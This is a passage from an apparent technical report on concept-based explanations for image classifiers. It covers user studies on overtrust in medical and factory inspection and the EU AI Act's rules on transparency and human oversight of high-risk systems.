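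An engineer should therefore check the classifier's output together with the explanation. If the logo barely changes the logits but changes the explanation, the explanation method is probably unstable. If both change, the explanation may have revealed a real fault in the classifier. If only the logits change, the explanation leaves out something that affected the classifier's output. *ConceptSMILE* had no classifier, so it couldn't distinguish these cases.

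Explanations can also be changed deliberately. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* describes attacks on bottleneck models that make small, calculated changes to an image to remove a concept from the explanation or add a false one without changing the predicted class. A clinician would then see a correct diagnosis explained by findings that don't match the image. An attacker needs a motive and access to the images, so a logo that appears in an image by accident is the more common worry.

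### How much the images of one concept may vary

The images assigned to a concept should share something that a person can name. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, the paper that introduced ICE. Participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and had to pick the matching concept from five candidates. They also described each candidate in one or two words. A group of images is coherent if most people give it the same description, such as "beak", rather than a mix such as "beak", "sky" and "yellow". The researchers report that the concepts from ICE's preferred method were easier to interpret than those from clustering, which ACE uses.

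Zhang and colleagues also criticise ACE because a concept's weight can differ from image to image. ICE avoids this by working at the last activation map, where in many networks each concept has the same weight for a class in every image.

A concept's images can be too coherent, however. If a network recognises pinholes only in bright light, at one size and in one place, its "pinhole" images would look very similar, but it would miss other pinholes. A varied group may mean that the network has learned what pinholes have in common.

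In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) tested whether people recognise and value this kind of variety. She showed 60 photographs of people near railway tracks to 33 participants, none of them train drivers. A simulated AI labelled each scene as dangerous or not and explained its decision with a concept, shown as five snippets that Müller had chosen by hand from other photographs. Participants then rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

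The snippets matched the photograph in different ways. For a person walking on the tracks, for example, they showed the following:

| Type of concept | Snippets | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalising | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking in various places, on and off the tracks | 39.9 |
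| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes, with no tracks | 31.9 |

The generalising concepts scored eight points lower than the precise ones, although Müller had expected them to do equally well because what matters for danger is being on the tracks. Their scores differed only slightly, and not significantly, from those of concepts that showed the same wrong action every time. Participants did notice when the relation to the tracks was wrong, and rated the AI much lower for it.

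Müller offers several possible reasons. People may not have noticed the actions, which they mentioned in fewer than 40% of the names they gave to the generalising concepts. They may also have assumed that an AI that looks for similar images should find the most similar ones possible. Their comments on variety within a concept were almost always critical. And the precise concepts may already have had about the right amount of variety, since they showed different people in different places.

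The participants were novices and no real AI was involved, so an experienced inspector might judge real concepts differently. Train drivers, for instance, pay much more attention to what people near the tracks are doing. Still, the result suggests that using human ratings to choose between explanation methods may favour the method with the most uniform pictures, even if the network has learned something broader.

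Müller suggests explaining to users why an AI needs to generalise, or adding a short label such as "being on tracks" to the snippets. A correct label could help an inspector see what a varied group of castings has in common. The engineer can test a label on the classifier by sorting the "pinhole" images into bright and dim ones, covering the holes in each group with plain metal, and comparing how far the logit for "defective" falls. If it falls by a similar amount in both groups, the network treats bright and dim pinholes alike, and the variety is no reason to reject the concept.

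## Preventing overtrust

A concept explanation can identify the right findings, mark them in the right place and stay the same from run to run, and still make decisions worse. An inspector who sees the word "pinhole" beside a neat outline may stop examining the casting. This is overtrust, which does the most harm when the output is wrong. European law addresses a closely related tendency called automation bias.

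### Accepting correct and wrong outputs

Two rates describe how a person relies on a classifier: the share of correct outputs she accepts, $a_{+}$, and the share of wrong outputs she accepts, $a_{-}$. Overtrust raises $a_{-}$, while undertrust lowers $a_{+}$. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and overruling wrong ones, which nobody does perfectly. A reviewer who can't tell correct outputs from wrong ones, and who would do worse than the classifier on her own, gets the best average result by accepting everything.

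If the decision is yes or no, overruling a wrong output gives the right answer. With $p$ as the share of outputs that are correct, the reviewer's accuracy is

$$p\,a_{+} + (1-p)(1-a_{-})$$

In a hypothetical inspection, a classifier labels 180 of 200 castings correctly and 20 incorrectly, and a new explanation makes the inspector more willing to accept its outputs.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
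|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted (of 180) | 162 (90%) | 171 (95%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 16 (80%) | 19 (95%) |
| Errors caught | 4 | 1 |
| Right decisions (of 200) | 166 (83%) | 172 (86%) |

Average accuracy rises by three percentage points, but the inspector catches one error instead of four. If the 20 wrong outputs are all defective castings labelled "sound", 19 of them now leave the factory instead of 16. She also accepts 95% of both right and wrong outputs, so her acceptance no longer helps to tell them apart.

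This is hard to see in average accuracy because wrong outputs are rare. When 90% of outputs are correct, a one-point rise in $a_{+}$ offsets a nine-point rise in $a_{-}$. Average accuracy becomes even less sensitive to overtrust as the classifier improves.

Small studies can also easily miss the change. If people catch four of 20 wrong outputs in one condition and one of 20 in the other, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. A study needs roughly 75 wrong outputs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 20% to 5% in the share caught, and more if the same few people judge them all.

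### How a concept explanation could cause overtrust

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of concept explanations on clinicians. Its classifier distinguishes melanomas from nevi (moles). It predicts characteristics that dermatologists use, such as "grey patterns" or "white lines", and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two that indicate melanoma. The screen lists the characteristics in words and outlines the matching regions of the lesion.

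Familiar terms like these may encourage overtrust, because a reader may assume that the classifier applies them as a colleague would. Bottleneck models often don't. In the ReCAP experiments on medical images, more than a quarter of an earlier method's correct diagnoses relied on at least one wrong finding. Chanda and colleagues tested the terms and the outlines together, so their results can't show the effect of the terms alone.

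A precise-looking mask may also cause overtrust. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a screening system that computes a heat map, groups the highlighted pixels with OPTICS (the clustering method that SPACE uses) and draws a circle around each group. The hospital's software displays these circles as standard image annotations, which a human reader might also use to mark a lesion. The position of a circle is informative, but its sharp edge depends on the clustering settings. None of the experiments in this section tests whether sharp edges cause overtrust, which would require showing the same prediction with a sharp outline to one group of people and with a blurred outline to another.

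Selected examples could mislead in a similar way. If a developer illustrates "pinhole" with the five clearest pinholes, the concept looks more reliable than it would with five random members of the group. In Müller's railway experiment, the choice of snippets changed how people rated an AI, but she did not measure how often they accepted wrong outputs.

Explanations may also confirm what the viewer already expected. Chanda and colleagues describe a dermatologist who sees a heat map over the lower left of a lesion, finds a suspicious feature there and assumes that it caused the diagnosis. They argue that naming the feature solves this problem. If the name is right, the dermatologist no longer has to guess which feature the classifier used, but one who already suspects melanoma and reads "grey patterns" will probably find some grey in the lesion.

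The study partly tested this last step. The clinicians had earlier chosen their own reasons for each diagnosis from the same list of characteristics. When they agreed with the classifier's diagnosis, they trusted it slightly more if its reasons overlapped with theirs. The correlation was only 0.087, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation in trust. Agreement on the diagnosis itself mattered much more. Trust scores averaged 7.55 when clinician and classifier agreed and 4.8 when they didn't.

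### Dermatologists shown named and located features

Chanda and colleagues asked 116 clinicians to diagnose about 15 images each, first without AI, then with the classifier's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and its explanation.

| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the classifier, all images | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
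| Agreement when the classifier was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The diagnosis alone clearly improved clinicians' accuracy. Adding the explanation did not significantly change accuracy, but it significantly increased agreement with the classifier. Agreement with wrong outputs rose by 4.8 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9), so the experiment neither establishes overtrust nor rules it out. If the classifier was wrong about as often as on its test set, each clinician saw only about three wrong outputs, which is very few for measuring a change of this size.

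The point estimates are still a little worrying because agreement with wrong outputs rose twice as much as overall agreement. Agreement with correct outputs therefore probably rose by less than 2.4 points. Overtrust would produce this pattern, but it could also be due to chance.

The paper's main positive findings are average increases of 17.5% in trust and 12.3% in clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses. These figures overstate the effect. The average scores it reports imply that trust rose from about 6.7 to 6.95 and confidence from about 7.5 to 7.8, or roughly 3.5% each. The difference probably arises because the researchers averaged the percentage change for each image. With that method, a score that rises from 2 to 4 counts as +100% and one that falls from 4 to 2 counts as −50%, so the two average to a 25% increase even though the mean score is unchanged.

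The increases are still statistically solid. But confidence rose while accuracy barely changed, and a clinician who is more confident in a wrong diagnosis is less likely to ask for a second opinion.

A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found that explanations improved accuracy. The 76 dermatologists each saw 16 images, half of which showed melanomas. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw an explanation, a significant difference. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

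This is the best evidence so far that a concept explanation can improve a clinician's decisions, though the effect is small. Each image counts for 6.25 points, so a gain of 2.8 points is less than half an image per dermatologist. Everyone also saw the images first with the plain diagnosis and later with the explanation. The researchers cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly, which makes it less likely that participants recalled their earlier answers, but they could still have improved through practice with the task and the classifier. A comparison group that saw the plain diagnosis twice would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

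The researchers suggest several reasons why their second study found an effect on accuracy when the first didn't. The classifier was better, participants didn't have to rate their trust and confidence, and the screen showed only the explanation with the highest confidence instead of all of them. Since all of these changed at once, we can't tell which one mattered.

The 2025 study also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. With the plain diagnosis, their gaze paused 19.6 times per image when they disagreed with the classifier and 14.2 times when they agreed. With explanations, the figures were 22.7 and 16.7. The dermatologists therefore looked harder at outputs that contradicted them, but overtrust concerns wrong outputs that nobody questions. For images the classifier got wrong, the eye-tracking analysis found no significant difference between the plain diagnosis and the explanation. The accuracy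 results are averages over all images, so they don't show whether the dermatologists caught more of the classifier's errors with explanations.

### Heat maps in clinics

Most experiments with professionals have used heat maps, which mark locations without naming concepts. These experiments show how people react to a marked location, but not what concept names contribute.

In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (2019), Sayres, Taly and colleagues asked ten ophthalmologists to grade 1,796 retinal photographs on the five-level scale of diabetic retinopathy. The doctors graded without help, with a model's scores for the five levels, or with the scores and a heat map.

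| Detecting moderate or worse retinopathy | Without help | Scores | Scores and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of affected eyes detected) | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Specificity (share of other eyes cleared) | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |

In most cases, adding the heat map to the scores had no benefit. When grading all five levels, scores with heat maps improved accuracy for patients with retinopathy but reduced it for patients without, possibly because even a healthy retina's heat map has a brightest spot, where a careful doctor may find something that resembles a microaneurysm. This wouldn't necessarily be overtrust in the model's grade, since the map could mislead the doctor even when the grade is correct.

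The number of unnecessary referrals depends on how many of the people screened are healthy. If 100 of 1,000 people screened have moderate or worse retinopathy, the averages in the table imply that adding heat maps to the scores would detect about one more case and lead to about five more unnecessary referrals. These differences are small and their confidence intervals overlap, so the calculation mainly shows why screening programmes should consider healthy eyes.

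An earlier summary of the project, *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), reports where heat maps did help. In a test with nine doctors and 1,804 images, the doctors gave exactly the right grade to 47.5% of diseased eyes without help, 56.9% with the model's scores, and 61.5% with both scores and heat maps. The model alone got 57.5%. The maps added most when the model was uncertain about an eye with some retinopathy, when the photograph was poor, and when the eye had signs that doctors often miss, such as laser scars, which are easy to recognise once pointed out.

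The results for brain scans were similar to those for the retinal images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 scans. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and a saliency map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The review judged only eight of its studies (15.7%) to have a low risk of bias.

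### Factory workers and radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran nearly the same experiment in a factory and in medicine for *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. Forty-eight Siemens factory workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards, and 113 radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. The researchers randomly gave participants either the AI's score from 0 to 100 or the same score with a heat map. They told participants that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often.

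| | Workers, score | Workers, score and heat map | Radiologists, score | Radiologists, score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct outputs accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The workers accepted more correct outputs and overruled more wrong ones, without taking longer. The radiologists also became more accurate on average, but they overruled fewer wrong outputs. The invented casting example had the same combination of results.

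However, the AI's published error rates imply that it was wrong on only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. On average, a radiologist with heat maps therefore accepted about 4.4 more of the 45 correct X-ray outputs than one without them, and caught about 0.35 fewer of the five wrong ones. The paper reports no significance test for the difference in wrong outputs caught, so it may be due to chance.

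Both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions, compared with 71.4% for the AI alone, so the heat maps didn't make them miss more lesions overall. The additional errors they accepted may have been false alarms, which lead to unnecessary CT scans, but the published averages don't show whether they were. Studies of overtrust should report missed disease and false alarms separately because their consequences are so different.

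### Clinicians with a biased model

The experiments so far used classifiers that made occasional mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, deliberately included models with a systematic bias. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They reviewed cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Each participant saw predictions from both a standard and a biased model, and randomly chosen participants also saw image explanations.

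| Change from the accuracy of 73.0% without AI | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The harm from the biased model was much larger than the benefit from the standard model. Explanations reduced that harm by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm. The interval allows for a moderate benefit, but even a benefit at its upper end would have left clinicians doing worse than without AI.

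According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. They exposed a cue that the classifier should not use, as the engineers in the casting example hoped explanations would. But while the engineers at Deevio had an expert, time and hundreds of images, the clinicians saw one patient at a time with a highlighted area on an X-ray, and most apparently didn't recognise what it meant or didn't act on it.

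A concept explanation might have worked better here, because the words "low bone density" are harder to overlook than a bright patch over the ribs. The study didn't test this. A good experiment would use the same biased models and show one group the heat map and another the named concept.

### Why the results differ

The strongest positive result comes from the task in which people could most easily verify the AI's output. Anyone who looks at the right place on a circuit board can see that a component is missing, and the workers knew what a sound board looks like. They had only about ten seconds per board, so a heat map that showed them where to look was valuable. Heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points for the workers and 6.3 points for non-experts recruited online, which suggests that checking the marked area required little special knowledge.

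Someone who looks at the marked area of a chest X-ray may still be unable to tell whether it shows a lesion. For respiratory failure, the decision also depends on symptoms and laboratory results that a heat map can't mark. Concept explanations also vary in how easy they are to check. An ophthalmologist can easily check "hard exudate" when a yellow deposit is outlined, but "grey patterns" is more a matter of opinion. In the 2024 melanoma study, two clinicians chose quite different characteristics for the same image, with an average overlap of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1.

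If a classifier is more accurate than the person using it, anything that makes her accept more outputs will raise her accuracy, even if it contains no information. This may explain part of the improvement in some studies. In the 2025 melanoma study, the classifier's balanced accuracy was 86.5% on the test set that supplied the images, while the dermatologists reached 82.7% with its help. They would probably have done better by accepting every output. A rise in their average accuracy therefore can't show that the explanations helped them tell right outputs from wrong ones.

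The factory result is more convincing in this respect because 73.1% of the workers with heat maps were more accurate than the AI alone, which nobody can achieve by accepting every AI prediction.

The 2024 and 2025 studies disagree on whether more experienced clinicians benefit more from explanations. In the 2024 study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a special magnifier) gained slightly more from them. Those who rarely used dermoscopy had the highest accuracy with the plain diagnosis and the largest drop when an explanation was added. The 2025 study found no link between experience and benefit, but it counted years as a dermatologist, while the 2024 study asked about regular use of dermoscopy. A dermatologist can practise for 20 years with little use of dermoscopy, so both findings may be right.

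Systematic errors may be harder to notice than occasional ones. An occasional mistake, such as one caused by dust on a circuit board, may look odd and prompt someone to check. A systematic bias gives the same plausible but wrong answer for every patient of a certain kind, and a clinician who sees three such patients may even take the consistency as a sign of reliability.

Literature reviews can make the evidence for explanations look more favourable than it is. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reports positive outcomes in 76 of 87 studies that compared people alone with people assisted by AI, but that comparison includes the benefit of the prediction itself, so it does not isolate the effect of explanations. The review found both positive and negative effects of explainability and displays of uncertainty, which featured in 53 studies.

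### Recording a judgement first

A clinician who writes down her own diagnosis before seeing the classifier's output has to examine the image without the classifier's influence. Senoner and colleagues mention remedies of this kind, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, but didn't test one. Several of the medical experiments first asked every participant for a judgement without AI, to measure the AI's effect. Because no one skipped this step, the experiments can't show whether it reduces overtrust.

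Even without such proof, the record is useful for finding harmful changes of mind. Suppose a hospital reviews 50 wrong outputs and finds that the clinician's first diagnosis was right in 30 of these cases. If she gave up the right diagnosis in 12 of the 30, the output or its explanation misled her in 40% of the cases she had first diagnosed correctly. The hospital should also count the cases in which a correct output made her drop a wrong diagnosis. If harmful changes become more frequent after the hospital introduces explanations, and helpful ones do not, the explanations are causing overtrust.

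A separate first verdict could nearly double inspection time, which was about five seconds per board for the factory workers. A factory could require this first verdict for a random tenth of the parts, which would be enough for monitoring but would protect only those parts. People who have committed to a verdict may also defend it against a correct output.

### Showing uncertainty and what remains unexplained

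There is only weak evidence that displaying a classifier's uncertainty makes people more careful. In the 2024 study, Chanda and colleagues displayed the classifier's certainty together with the explanation. Average trust was 6.95 for certain predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones. The clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses was 0.13 points lower when the classifier was uncertain, but it had already been 0.07 points lower on the same images before they saw the classifier's certainty.

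This was not a randomised test of the display, and it concerned the certainty of the prediction rather than of each concept. Still, a certainty score that hardly changes people's trust is unlikely to prevent much overtrust.

Showing scores for several possible answers may work better than showing a single certainty value. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) describes an eye with moderate retinopathy that two of three ophthalmologists had graded as healthy. The model also scored "no retinopathy" highest, but it gave some weight to "moderate". All three doctors who saw the full set of scores chose the right grade. This is a single selected example and not proof, but it shows how a display can help even when the model's top answer is wrong. The equivalent for concepts would be to show "haemorrhage 0.55, microaneurysm 0.45" instead of just "haemorrhage".

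Explanations should also show how much of the prediction the listed concepts leave unexplained, which is completeness applied to a single image. Suppose the logit for "defective" is 3.0 above a neutral baseline, and the concepts "pinhole" and "deformed edge" contribute 0.5 and 0.4. The remaining 2.1, or 70%, is unexplained. A third bar labelled "not explained" would show this remainder, which a chart scaled to fit only the two contributions would hide. None of the experiments described here included such a bar, so its effect on decisions remains to be measured.

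Because the certainty display achieved so little, it may be safer for the software to send any casting with an uncertain concept or a large unexplained share to a second inspector. The safeguard would then not depend on the first inspector noticing a number and interpreting it correctly.

### Contrasting examples and known errors

A contrasting example shows what would have led to a different output. Cabour and colleagues applied this idea in their proposed interface for aircraft parts, which compares the evidence for two similar types of defect. Another kind of contrasting example is the counterfactual image, a copy of the original with small changes that alter the classifier's prediction. In one of the more reliable studies in the 2026 review of medical imaging, 118 people saw either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heat map. The counterfactual images did significantly better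 on understanding, trust and satisfaction.

Better understanding is promising, but more trust helps only if people still reject wrong outputs. The participants weren't clinicians either. Adding examples may not be enough. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), 121 participants received the AI's advice with similar examples, with the contribution of each feature, or with information about how well the AI performs. Each group detected 60% to 62% of the infected patients on average. By this measure, information about the AI's performance was as useful as an explanation, and it is much easier to provide.

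Training clinicians on known errors could plausibly help with the problem of the biased models. The clinicians saw highlighted bones, but this helps only someone who knows that a classifier may use age as a shortcut. In the dog-classifier study by Adebayo and colleagues, a warning about spurious cues led people who saw TCAV scores to rate the faulty model lower. But they lowered their rating of the normal model just as much, so the warning may have made them more sceptical in general without helping them spot the faulty model.

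Good training should therefore mix wrong outputs with correct ones and reveal the correct answer after each decision. For castings, it could include sound parts that the classifier rejected because of a reflection and defective parts that it accepted. Inspectors should also face some kinds of errors they haven't practised on, since the classifier may make new kinds of errors in the factory.

A factory can keep testing its inspectors by adding images with known wrong outputs to their daily work. Wrong outputs are otherwise too rare to show how reliably inspectors catch them. At the error rate in the Siemens experiment, an inspector would have to check 3,000 boards to see 75 wrong outputs.

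### Withholding unreliable explanations

The retinopathy screening system that uses circles shows them only when it predicts disease. Its developers chose this rule mainly because heat maps increase grading time. The rule also avoids drawing attention to harmless spots on eyes that the system correctly classifies as healthy, which might prevent some of the loss of accuracy that Sayres and colleagues found. It can't help with false alarms, because a healthy eye that the system wrongly classifies as diseased still gets circles, which may make the error more convincing.

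In the 2025 melanoma study, Chanda and colleagues showed only the explanation with the highest confidence. They point out that this explanation is more likely to be correct and less likely to overwhelm the reader. But showing it alone also hides every doubtful characteristic, so the classifier may look more certain than it is. Adding a line such as "two further characteristics uncertain" would correct that impression without filling the screen.

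High confidence doesn't guarantee reliability, so whether to withhold an explanation should depend on a test of the explanation itself, such as covering the area in the concept's mask. If covering the area only lowers the logit for "defective" from 3.0 to 2.9, the area had little effect on the prediction, and the screen should display a message that no reliable explanation is available. An empty space would be worse, because the inspector might think the classifier found nothing unusual.

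Before deployment, developers should test whether people respond to the content of an explanation or merely to its presence. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) uses a design that could answer this. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the items of the explanations so that they no longer made medical sense, without telling the clinicians. A factory could do the same with archived castings by swapping the concept names and masks between parts while leaving the classifier's outputs unchanged. If inspectors accept outputs with swapped explanations as often as with real ones, the explanations aren't helping them check the outputs.

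## What the law requires of explanations and human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make sure that users can interpret and overrule the output. A concept explanation may help with both, but neither the Act nor the US rules for medical software require one. "High-risk" is a legal category with its own conditions, so a classifier whose mistakes could kill someone may fall outside it.

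### When a classifier counts as high-risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classes AI systems as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, including those on medical devices, lifts and machinery. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, including some in critical infrastructure.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) divide the first route into two conditions, both of which a system must meet. It must be a regulated product or a safety component of one. The law on that product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent organisation, usually a notified body, checks the product before it goes on sale. The Commission published the draft in May 2026. Its introductory part, the European Commission's *Draft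 Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A retinopathy classifier sold for diagnosis is a medical device in its own right. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is at least class IIa, and devices of that class need a notified body. The classifier therefore meets both conditions. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that the draft guidelines don't specify types of device, so a manufacturer has to start from the device's class.

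A system that inspects castings is harder to classify as high-risk or not. Suppose a camera photographs brake disks on a conveyor belt and a classifier rejects those with pinholes. The European Commission treats a safety component as something that is, or is meant to be, part of the regulated product, but this system stays in the factory and is not part of the disk. It might count as part of an inspection machine, but a missed pinhole doesn't make that machine more dangerous to the people beside it. On this reading, the classifier is not high-risk, although its mistakes could cause a crash.

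In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The new Article 6(1a), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control. A pinhole in a brake disk is a safety matter, so this exclusion wouldn't cover the factory's system. Under Article 6(1b), a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, and a lawyer could argue that missing a pinhole is such a failure. The argument probably fails, because Article 6(1) still requires a component of a regulated product and a third-party assessment. No court has decided the point, so the company should record its reasoning.

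An industrial vision system can be high-risk when it protects people from a machine. The European Commission gives the example of a system that detects a person in a robot's working area and stops the robot. This system is a safety component of machinery, and it is high-risk if the Machinery Regulation puts it in a category that requires third-party assessment. One such category covers safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning.

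Concrete structures are not among the products in Annex I, so a crack detector for bridges would normally become high-risk only through Annex III. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, lists three conditions. The provider must intend the tool as a safety component. The tool must serve the management and operation of road traffic or another listed service, such as the water supply. The organisation using it must also be a designated "critical entity" under a separate directive, so the same tool could be high-risk for one bridge owner but not for another.

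The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* are similar to this case but do not settle it. A system that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges is high-risk because its failure could leave people on a bridge that is about to collapse, while predictive maintenance is not high-risk if it is only one precaution among several. A tool that sorts photographs for an engineer who inspects the bridge anyway resembles the maintenance example. If the owner stopped those inspections and relied on the tool to decide when to close the bridge, the tool would be much closer to the heavy-object example.

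### Application dates and routes after the Omnibus

The European Union postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I. For the systems discussed here, this gives the following picture:

| System | Likely classification | Route | Duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy classifier sold for diagnosis | High-risk | Article 6(1), within the medical device assessment | From 2 August 2028 |
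| Classifier that only sorts castings | Not high-risk | – | – |
| Vision system that stops a robot near a person | High-risk if the machinery rules call for third-party assessment | Article 6(1), with duties set in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Crack detector as one of several checks on a bridge | Not high-risk | – | – |
| Crack detector that a critical entity relies on to close a bridge | Probably high-risk | Article 6(2) and Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |

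The AI Act's requirements for medical devices and machinery take effect on the same date, but no longer through the same legal route. Medical devices remain in Section A of Annex I, where the AI Act applies directly. The manufacturer goes through one conformity assessment under the device rules, which includes the AI Act's requirements. These requirements could still be reduced, because the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already gives equal protection and which AI Act duties can therefore be limited, potentially including those in Articles 13 and 14 on transparency and human oversight.

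The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should then, in principle, not need a separate assessment under each law. The provisions the Commission must carry over include Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 26, which sets duties for organisations that use a system.

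Systems already on the market when the new duties take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly. For example, a company that lawfully sells the first unit of a retinopathy classifier before August 2028 can keep selling that model under this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

Retraining a classifier to remove a shortcut might count as a significant change and bring new legal duties, which could discourage companies from making the repair. This disincentive is weaker for medical devices because the device rules separately require manufacturers to correct unsafe products.

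Article 4 already requires providers and users of most of the systems in the table, including those that are not high-risk, to support their staff's AI literacy. It does not cover the vision system that stops a robot if that system is high-risk, because only a few of the Act's provisions still apply to high-risk AI in machinery. The Omnibus softened the duty, so providers and users no longer have to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. A foundry could meet part of the duty by teaching inspectors what a concept score means.

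### Interpretable output under Article 13

Article 13 applies to the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The system must be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the intended purpose, the accuracy and how the provider measured it, and known circumstances that may lead to risks. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

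The Act doesn't define "interpret". On a narrow reading, a clinician can interpret "level 2, score 0.8" if she knows what level 2 means and how often grades with that score are correct. On a broader reading, she also needs to know which findings led to the grade. The words "where applicable" favour the narrow reading, because they would be unnecessary if every high-risk system had to explain its outputs. Even on the broader reading, Article 13 doesn't prescribe a method, so a provider could use a heat map or similar past cases instead of concepts. The Commission has to issue guidelines on these requirements, which may leave less room for disagreement.

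A provider that includes a concept explanation has more to document. If "haemorrhage" on the screen means at least one haemorrhage and not a count, the provider should explain this in the instructions, or a clinician may misinterpret the output. The same applies if a mask extends well beyond the lesion.

### Human oversight and automation bias under Article 14

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and decide to disregard or reverse it. The Article lists "the interpretation tools and methods available" as an example of what to take into account when interpreting output. A concept explanation would be such a tool, but the Article does not require the provider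 to build one.

Article 14 also requires that people overseeing the system be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This is a modest requirement, because there is little evidence that awareness alone makes people catch more errors. The Article sets no limit on how many wrong outputs users may accept.

But the provider must also manage the system's risks under Article 9. If adding the word "haemorrhage" and an outline made clinicians accept more wrong grades, the explanation would be a risk. The most direct evidence that it isn't one would come from a trial that includes enough wrong outputs.

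Deployers of high-risk AI systems must also follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (SpringLex, 2024), an unofficial copy of the Article. A clinic that forbids its staff to overrule the grader would fail the requirement to give overseers authority, even if the explanations were excellent.

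### The right to an explanation under Article 86

Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects her and she considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision, but it need not describe what happened inside the network.

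The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. It therefore doesn't apply to a bridge inspection tool, or to a retinopathy classifier that is high-risk only as a medical device. It could apply if a public authority used an AI system to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, which is an Annex III use. Grading a retinal photograph is not normally such a decision.

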